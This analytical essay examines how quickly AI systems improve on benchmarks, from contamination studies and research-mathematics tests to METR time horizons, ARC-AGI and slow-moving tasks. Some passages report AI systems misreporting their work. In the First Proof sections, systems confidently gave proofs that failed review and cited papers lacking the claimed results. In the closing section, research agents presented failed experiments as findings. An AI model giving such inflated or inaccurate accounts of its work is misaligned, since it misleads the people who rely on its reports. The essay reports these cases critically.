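The errors in FrontierMath Tier 4 had little effect on the overall speed of progress. About 60% of the old private problems were sound, so a system that solved 5% of the old set might have solved about 8% of a corrected one. Measured from 8%, the gain to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% would be about 6.1 in log-odds instead of 6.6. The errors did affect when the benchmark was solved. If every faulty problem had rejected correct answers, no model could have scored much above 60% on the old set, so none could have reached the 80% threshold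 for solving it. The June correction then made part of several months' progress appear all at once.

It is unclear how much contamination has sped up progress on benchmarks in general. Deveci and Ataman write that nobody generally knows whether models saturate a benchmark because they have improved or because they have seen it. Retests on newly written problems can give a more direct answer. A leak through OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, at least, cannot explain the rapid early progress on Tier 4. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. Less than a year later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI.

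## Results on newly written and unsolved problems

When a problem is written after a model has been trained, neither the problem nor its answer can be in the training data, and nobody can have tuned the model on it. This makes new problems the cleanest check on whether fast benchmark gains are real. If a model does as well on new problems as on old ones of the same difficulty, its old score did not come from leaks or tuning. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the new problems may be more difficult.

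### Rebuilding ImageNet and GSM8K

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. By then, researchers had been tuning classifiers on the original images for most of a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the classifiers stayed in almost the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, so the newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the others. They should have lost the most if tuning had produced the recent gains.

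Most of the drop probably came from the photographs. Recht and colleagues had tried to choose new images whose labels human labellers accepted as often as those of the old images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that only a few people had judged each image, so some images had high acceptance rates by chance and were harder than they looked. After correcting for this, they could explain all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop.

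*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) tested language models on a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI and matched them to the originals in difficulty. The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a later one. Some model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization had raised their GSM8K scores. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little, so contamination did not explain their scores. Uneven drops like these can reorder models that had similar scores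 on the old test.

### First Proof's first batch

School arithmetic is now too easy for the best models, so newer tests of this kind use research mathematics. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but had never published them, and kept them encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions. Each proof was at most about five pages long.

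The organisers had first tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, they found that the best public systems struggled with many of the questions when given a single attempt. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

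OpenAI used an unreleased model that it was still training. OpenAI's chief scientist first said that six proofs were probably correct. After the organisers published their commentary, OpenAI decided that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) lists five proofs as likely correct. The model could solve two of these problems when OpenAI first tried it, and at least three more as training continued.

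OpenAI's count of five and the organisers' count of two measure different things. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. According to The Sociable, the rules did not allow people to contribute mathematical ideas, but the organisers did not enforce any rules. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed solutions to two problems, which other people were still checking. Their first lesson was that one prompt is not enough.

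*First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, from the Harvard Department of Mathematics, says that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. It adds that some of the proofs were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work people had done.

### Expert grading in the second batch

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) shows that a claim about AI and research mathematics can leave unspecified the cost, the amount of human supervision, the field, the success rate and the quality of the result. The first batch of First Proof problems left most of these unspecified. For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves. They gave each system ten new problems once and allowed it 24 hours to return proofs without human help.

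They tested GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem, and three academic harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymised proofs as they would for a journal, with two or three referees per proof. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. A proof with a real gap could still pass if the referee was sure that a specialist could repair it without another check.

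The systems returned 39 proofs, and seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. First Proof's later figures imply seven for ProofCouncil and five for GPT-5.5 Pro. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. Technical faults left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6 and disrupted the Momus run.

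Problem 3 shows why such a count can be uncertain. It takes a weighted average of independent yes-or-no variables, each "yes" with probability $p$, and asks for which $p$ the average reaches its mean with probability at least $p$. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality for all $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil did not find the connection behind this result, but it proved the inequality for $p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on, and for another family of values that appears to be new. It also found counterexamples for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed the proof, although neither it nor the mathematicians' proof covers every value of $p$.

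A model can't have memorised the answer to a new problem, but it may still know a published proof that needs only modest changes. Richard Schwartz of Brown University based problem 2 on his 2025 theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and changed the setting so that nobody could simply cite the theorem. Three systems solved the problem by adapting his proof, and ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places without mentioning it. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might work on it for years.

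Problem 5 is better evidence of original work. The task is to determine whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Three mathematicians took four to five weeks to solve it, and one system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees. The referees also noticed that AI proofs often gave routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest ones superficially, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

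### A third batch and the pace of progress

First Proof tested five systems on another ten problems in October 2026. This time a wrong answer could lose points, to give systems a reason to leave a problem blank. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). ProofCouncil, which now used GPT-6 Astra, got nine right, and Astra alone got seven. An academic harness called MerLean got four. Anthropic's Siege got three and left five blank. Humanize, built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, got none.

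| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Four verdicts | Scores from −1 to 1 |
| OpenAI model without a harness | At most 2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 5 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ProofCouncil | Not tested | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| Solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

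The fourth row is the closest to a consistent series, but it does not give a clear rate of progress because the problems, models and grading changed each time, and ten problems is a very small sample. The rise from five to seven is only about one standard error. The rise from two to seven is stronger evidence of progress, but still borderline by the usual standards (p ≈ 0.07).

Some of the changes probably made progress look slower than it was. Problems with longer proofs are likely to be harder, and negative scores discourage guessing. The organisers of the second batch also tried candidate problems on current models for up to 30 minutes each, but this filter cannot have made the batch much harder, because they discarded only two candidates at this stage. The models solved none of the ten problems that made it into the test. Other changes could have made progress look faster. For example,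 the organisers found that AI systems did best on problems that resembled published results, and the third batch may have contained more such problems.

Costs clearly improved. First Proof (2026) reports that running OpenAI's model cost $36 in October, down from $117 in June, and that ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much as Astra alone for two more correct answers. Astra still used the literature poorly, and only four of its ten proofs had adequate citations.

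Humanize's failure suggests that public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of some models more than others, much as GSM8K did. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks. But First Proof's reviewers judged Kimi K3's proofs generally weaker than those of GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. That would put Humanize at least ten months behind.

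A four-month gap alone could cause a large difference in scores if the problems were similarly difficult. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month gap equals five points. With a slope of 0.4, a model five points behind one that solves 70% of the problems would solve about 24%, and would fail all ten about 6% of the time, so the zero alone is not decisive. It also comes from only one open model in one harness, and the harness may have caused the failures.

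### Announced solutions without a success rate

AI systems have also begun to solve problems that no person had solved. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem posed by Paul Erdős. In November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code, and several proof-checking programs accepted it.

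Results like these show what AI can do at least once, but not how often it succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose their failures. Companies also often omit the costs and the amount of human guidance. When OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, one of its researchers acknowledged that attempts on other major problems had failed, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not say how many.

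OpenAI's October 2026 release comes closer to giving a success rate. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 719 manuscripts in 372 families of results. That is about one family for every 11 problems, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate because a family can contain several proofs or consequences of the same discovery. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Only about 42% of the main results had computer-checked versions.

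A problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that listed them as open, objected that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he had not known about.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, who died in 1996. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI turned some of the open problems into a benchmark. They chose the problems and set the budget before testing any model.

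Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered the hardest and most interesting. Each had to be one whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. By contrast, many of the Erdős problems that AI had already solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

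A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier and check its proof as it works. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra had nearly saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, where the answers are known, so its 3% shows that these conjectures are much harder, at least within this budget.

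Astra also solved a third problem in the benchmark run, but this solution did not count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, the third solution cost $405.

Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Including these, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

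| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

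Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers, none larger than $N$, in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first $n$ powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, with $N = 2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that $N$ can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best sets mathematicians had found had $N$ at about $0.22 \cdot 2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has $N$ below that fraction of $2^n$.

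The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions. This is true of a few problems near the limit of Astra's ability, but there is no sign that spending more helps on most others. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures that Astra never solved. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only about 3%.

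The repeated attempts also help with comparing models. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, ten attempts in total, and the other four models each failed on both, so its lead on those two problems is probably real. On its own, a difference of two solutions against none in 68 attempts could easily be luck.

By 29 October, about two months after Bloom picked the 68 problems for their apparent difficulty, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Progress on unsolved problems has therefore been fast too, but the 25% is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because it counts solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts. These solutions can now enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI can correct for that by comparing models only on problems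 that nobody had solved before the models' training data ended, but the list of such problems will keep shrinking.

### What unsolved problems can show

A model cannot have memorised a complete solution to an unsolved problem, because none exists. Solving one also directly shows that AI can extend a field, while a high score on answered questions shows only that it can catch up with people. But solving an unsolved problem does not prove that the model had a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even famous problems can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked.

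A failure on an unsolved problem is much weaker evidence about a model's ability than a failure on a First Proof problem. First Proof's problems all have short human proofs, and their authors usually recorded how long the proofs had taken them, so a failure means that a system could not do something specialists had done. A model that fails on an Erdős problem may have been close to a solution, or the solution may require centuries more mathematics. Some problems may even be impossible to prove or disprove within Lean's rules. The highest possible score on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and if scores stopped rising, it would be unclear whether models had stopped improving or had reached that maximum.

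Epoch AI's older collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and a similar benchmark, HorizonMath, use programs to check solutions. They can therefore include only problems that ask for an object a program can test, such as a graph or a formula. This excludes most open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of its Open Problems have no solution because the required object does not exist. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because the checking programs could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

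Lean allows a much wider range of problems, and a model can succeed by disproving a false conjecture. But a model may also find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's library. Astra's 3% could therefore understate its mathematical ability considerably. The figure could also overstate Astra's ability in other fields, since Erdős worked mostly on number theory and combinatorics, where many questions are easy to state, and seven of the 68 conjectures concern a single type of number set.

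Passing Lean's check also does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but mathematicians reading the paper cannot rely on Lean's check because it was of a different argument.

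*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures that mathematicians had stated in their work, because hand-picked problems like Bloom's and announced breakthroughs don't show how AI would do on an ordinary open question. People had still chosen these questions as worth asking, so the test doesn't measure whether AI can choose one itself, which is often the harder part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing that ability.

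## Tasks on which progress has been slow

Most benchmarks that models have solved within a year or two test mathematics, programming, science questions or puzzles. It is harder to say whether models improve as quickly on other tasks, because people often confuse low ability with slow improvement. A single low score shows only that models are bad at a task now. Measuring how quickly they are improving requires several scores on the same test, months or years apart.

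### The time horizon

Percentages on different tests have no common unit, so they are a poor way to compare levels of ability across fields. METR instead measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This expresses ability in minutes or hours, and the rate of improvement as the time the horizon takes to double.

The curve that METR fits to a model's results, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice tests, gives the probability of success on a task as

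$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, $c$ is the chance of guessing right and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The slope $\beta$ shows how much harder longer tasks are for the model. METR's software tasks have an average slope of about 0.6. With that slope and no guessing, a model with a horizon of one hour succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

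The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unsupervised. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR takes most of its timings from contractors who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

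### METR's comparison across domains

METR's original tasks all involve software or research, where AI companies have worked hardest. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields with almost no new testing. It used nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some information about how long the problems take people, along with records of Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD.

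When scores were available for separate problems or difficulty levels, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. When only an overall score was available, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method.

| Domain | Main data | Level in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
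| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, mock AIME exams, GPQA | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Self-driving | Distance between driver interventions in Teslas | Not on a comparable footing | About 20 months |
| Video understanding | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Over 50% right on hour-long videos | No meaningful horizon |

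Models' time horizon on computer use was short but grew at a normal rate. If it was 50 times shorter than their horizon on software tasks, it was 5.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of just under two years, which is also METR's estimate.

Self-driving improved slowly, and the effect of a slow rate becomes much larger over time. A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold.

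The self-driving figure is also the hardest to compare with the others. METR converted the distance between interventions into driving time, then multiplied by $\ln 2$ to estimate the time within which the system has a 50% chance of failing, assuming a constant failure rate. Drivers may use FSD mainly where they trust it, and METR thinks that Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead of Tesla. Tesla's cars also drive on real roads, while all the other figures come from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work. So the slow progress could be specific to driving or to Tesla, or it could be typical of real-world use.

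Some of the other estimates rest on rough timings. Thomas Kwa of METR attempted 28 MATH problems himself and based the times for LiveCodeBench on his preparation for job interviews. OSWorld had only overall scores, so its slope is a guess. The method failed for video questions because the length of a video hardly predicts whether a model answers correctly.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but people tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect AI to acquire soon, which weakens this evidence. METR also had only one domain with very short time horizons, computer use, and could not tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

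### What newer results have changed

Scores on computer use have kept rising. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. The article also reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, passing the human baseline of 72.4%. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best purpose-built agent.

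These scores are weak evidence of how well models do longer work, because the median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. Epoch AI also found, according to Digitalic, that about 15% of the tasks can be done from a command line without the graphical interface. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduces a much harder successor with 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. In its first results, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of them.

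If every task took the median time and the slope were 0.6, that score of 20.6% would correspond to a horizon of about 20 minutes. In early 2025 the horizon was about two minutes (a fiftieth of METR's 100 minutes for software), so it would have doubled every four to five months. The 20-minute estimate may be too high, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. That suggests a horizon closer to seven minutes and a doubling time of about eight months. Either rate is much faster than METR's figure for self-driving.

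Computer use still lags behind software. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. That is 36 times a computer-use horizon of 20 minutes and about 100 times one of seven minutes, so the gap seems roughly as wide as it was in 2025.

The method that made rates comparable across fields no longer gives a precise rate for software, the field where models are strongest. The software estimate now has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the Opus 4.6 result to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

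### ARC-AGI-1 and its five slow years

The first version of ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, looked like the best example of a task that AI could not learn. François Chollet, then at Google, published it in 2019. The winning program in a 2020 public contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize later reported that GPT-3 scored 0% and that GPT-4o, released four years after GPT-3, scored 5%.

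Then, during the 2024 ARC Prize contest, the best score on the hidden puzzles jumped from 33% to 55.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit for commercial models and 87.5% with far more computation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 98% in early 2026. After gaining five points in four years, models had gone from 5% to near the maximum in less than two.

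Progress was slow partly because few large companies took the benchmark seriously before 2024. Scores rose that year after ARC Prize offered more than $1 million. A shortage of data may also have slowed progress, since the public training set had only 400 puzzles. The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested had trained on most of them. Checking answers was not an obstacle, because every puzzle has an answer key.

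The strongest evidence suggests that progress was slow because earlier language models could hardly adapt to each new puzzle. Larger models trained in the old way barely improved. GPT-4.5, which was much bigger than GPT-4o but not a reasoning model, scored only about 10% in 2025. Two quite different methods did work. Contest entrants briefly retrained a small model on each puzzle's own examples before it answered, and o3 reasoned at length about each puzzle. Both methods use computation to adapt to the particular puzzle.

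ARC-AGI-1 resisted the methods that existed in early 2024, but scores jumped within the next two years. Nothing in the earlier flat curve indicated that a jump was coming. Ott and colleagues found a similar pattern, a long flat period followed by a burst, in more than a fifth of the curves they studied. But ARC-AGI-1 is famous partly because it was solved, so it cannot show how often resistant tasks are eventually solved. The new methods also did not master the underlying skill at once, since the best early score on ARC-AGI-2 was only 3.0%.

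### Five present candidates

The same four explanations apply to tasks on which models do badly today, and each predicts something different. If answers are hard to check, progress should speed up once somebody builds an automatic check. If data are scarce, adding examples should help. If few people have tried the task, scores should rise soon after companies take an interest. Scores should stay low despite automatic checks, plentiful data and years of work only if models lack some underlying ability.

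| Task | Recent result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Full completion of OSWorld 2.0 tasks | About 30% to just over 40%, summer 2026 | 20.6%, June 2026 |
| Reading analogue clocks | About 50%, 2026 AI Index | About 13%, September 2025 |
| Classifying deliberately altered images (CIFAR-10) | About 74%, 2024 | About 44%, 2017 |
| Household tasks by robots | About 12%, 2026 AI Index | No comparable series |
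| Writing judged by people | No agreed score | No comparable series |

Only the altered images combine a long record with slow improvement.

### Long computer tasks

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It has to read a guide, find the right amounts in emails and bank records, and recover an employee's details from an old report. A new email may also arrive and change what the claim should contain. The benchmark reports a full completion rate, which counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint (27 on average), and a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Opus 4.8 had a full completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

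Full completion is a strict measure because an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task. If checkpoints were independent, an agent would need a 94.3% chance of passing each one to complete 20.6% of tasks with 27 checkpoints. Raising that chance to 97.5% would bring full completion to 50%. Real checkpoints are far from independent. If they were independent, an agent with a partial score of 54.8% would finish almost no tasks. Even so, once an agent is fairly reliable, a small drop in errors can produce a large rise in full completion.

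Scores on OSWorld 2 rose soon after its release. The software vendor Vellum relays Anthropic's full completion rates of 39.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. These rates probably overstate the models' performance. Steel.dev's results tracker, *osworld 2*, notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run, and lists only 31.4% for Opus 5 in a run by Snorkel AI, which co-created the benchmark. OpenAI's reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks.

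Checking is not a serious obstacle here, since programs determine about 88% of the score and a language model judges the rest. But attempts are expensive, at about $72 per task for the best early configuration. Data are probably scarce too. XLANG Lab found that complete professional workflows are rarely public because they contain sensitive information. Lack of effort can explain only the first scores, since by August *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) had described software that combines mouse clicks with shell commands and had tested it on these tasks.

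Some evidence also points to a missing ability. Agents did worst when they had to find information they had not been given or keep it up to date. They used less than 7% of their actions to recover from and repair mistakes, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same with 150 steps as with 500. But models have since improved without any obvious change of method, so a hard barrier is unlikely.

Models still make simple mistakes, even though their scores have improved. Clicking was the most common problem when OSWorld came out in 2024, and inaccurate clicks were still one of the main causes of failure on *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

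### Clocks and altered images

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index cites reading analogue clocks as an example of AI's uneven abilities. The best model read them correctly about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the same period, models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The low score is surprising because training data should be easy to produce and answers easy to check, since a program can draw any number of clocks and record the time on each. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time on Analog Clocks?* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) reports that additional training made GPT-4.1 better at reading clocks like those it had been trained on, but that it still struggled with unfamiliar designs, such as clocks with distorted faces or altered hands.

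Even so, progress on clock reading has not been slow. When ClockBench, a test with unusual clock faces, came out in September 2025, the best model scored about 13%. The top score rose to 50% in roughly half a year, a gain of 1.9 in log-odds, or about 0.3 a month. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose less than half as fast. The most natural explanation for the poor start is that developers had put little effort into clock reading, since hardly any customers need a language model to read a clock.

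Progress has been slow on making classifiers robust to altered images. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change people barely notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. The standard test applies such changes to the tiny images in CIFAR-10. The best classifiers get nearly all the unaltered images right, but on altered ones, a well-known method from 2017 scored about 44%, and the best in 2024 scored about 74%.

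That is a gain of 1.3 in log-odds over seven years, or about 0.015 a month. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose almost 30 times as fast. Progress on this benchmark has been slow even though thousands of papers deal with the problem and results are easy to check, since the images have labels and a program generates the attacks. This suggests that easy checking is not enough for rapid progress.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) partly explain the slow progress in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They found that people's accuracy on altered images levels off at about 90%, because some alterations make an image look like something else. Their best classifier used many artificially generated training images, so more data help. But they predict that classifiers' accuracy grows slowly with computation and also levels off near 90%, and they consider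 it impractical to get much further by scale alone.

A missing ability best explains the slow progress, though two other explanations have some merit. AI companies have much less to gain from work on tiny images than from work on software, so nobody has spent nearly as much on tiny images as on a leading language model. The test is also less reliable than an answer key, because a classifier that withstands every known attack may fail against a new one. Several early defences looked strong until someone tested them with more thorough attacks.

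### Robots

The AI Index reports that robots have a success rate of about 12% on household tasks, but nearly 90% on RLBench, a set of mostly simpler tasks for a simulated robot arm. This gap is what one would expect if easily repeated practice were important, since a simulated arm can attempt a task thousands of times in parallel, while a real one takes minutes per attempt, may break something, and needs a person to put the objects back. But because the two tests differ in difficulty, the gap does not measure the effect of moving from simulation to a real home.

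Scarce data is the other usual explanation. The internet contains vast amounts of text but few records of the forces and movements involved in folding a shirt. Self-driving is a good test of this explanation because Tesla collects enormous amounts of driving data from its customers' cars. METR estimates that Tesla's system still improved about five times more slowly than models did on software. Plentiful data may not be enough when failures are rare, serious and hard to reproduce.

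Lack of effort is now an unlikely explanation for the slow progress, given the money going into robotics. It is unclear whether a general ability is missing. A single success rate doesn't show how quickly performance is improving, so progress from 12% could be fast or slow.

### Writing judged by people

For writing, the obstacle lies mostly in the judging. In Majumdar's theory, the gap between a task's maximum reliability and perfection has two parts:

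$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The resolvable part, $\delta_r$, comes from existing information that the model lacks, such as what a client wants a speech to achieve. The subjective part, $\delta_u$, comes from differences of taste that information cannot settle. A proof has neither part, a medical diagnosis may have only the resolvable part, and a short story has both.

One experiment suggests that much of the gap can be closed. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had models and trained writers imitate award-winning authors in short passages. When the models received only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. When the models were trained further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages for both style and quality.

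Targeted data were therefore enough to reverse the result, which is hard to explain if models simply lack the ability to write well. But imitating a known author for a page is easier to specify than writing a good novel, and it requires less judgement about what is worth saying. No long series of comparable human ratings exists, so nobody knows how fast AI writing is improving.

### Research without an answer key

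METR measured its time horizons on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Scientific research is messier still, because the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. One question concerned the personas of language models, and the other asked for a way to detect when tabular data have changed. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions,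 reviewed the results.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI tools to review its drafts. The organisers intervened only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable version.

The engineering went well. Both agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the organisers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

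Reviewers gave the agents' two research papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and then presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals for detecting changed data, none of which worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

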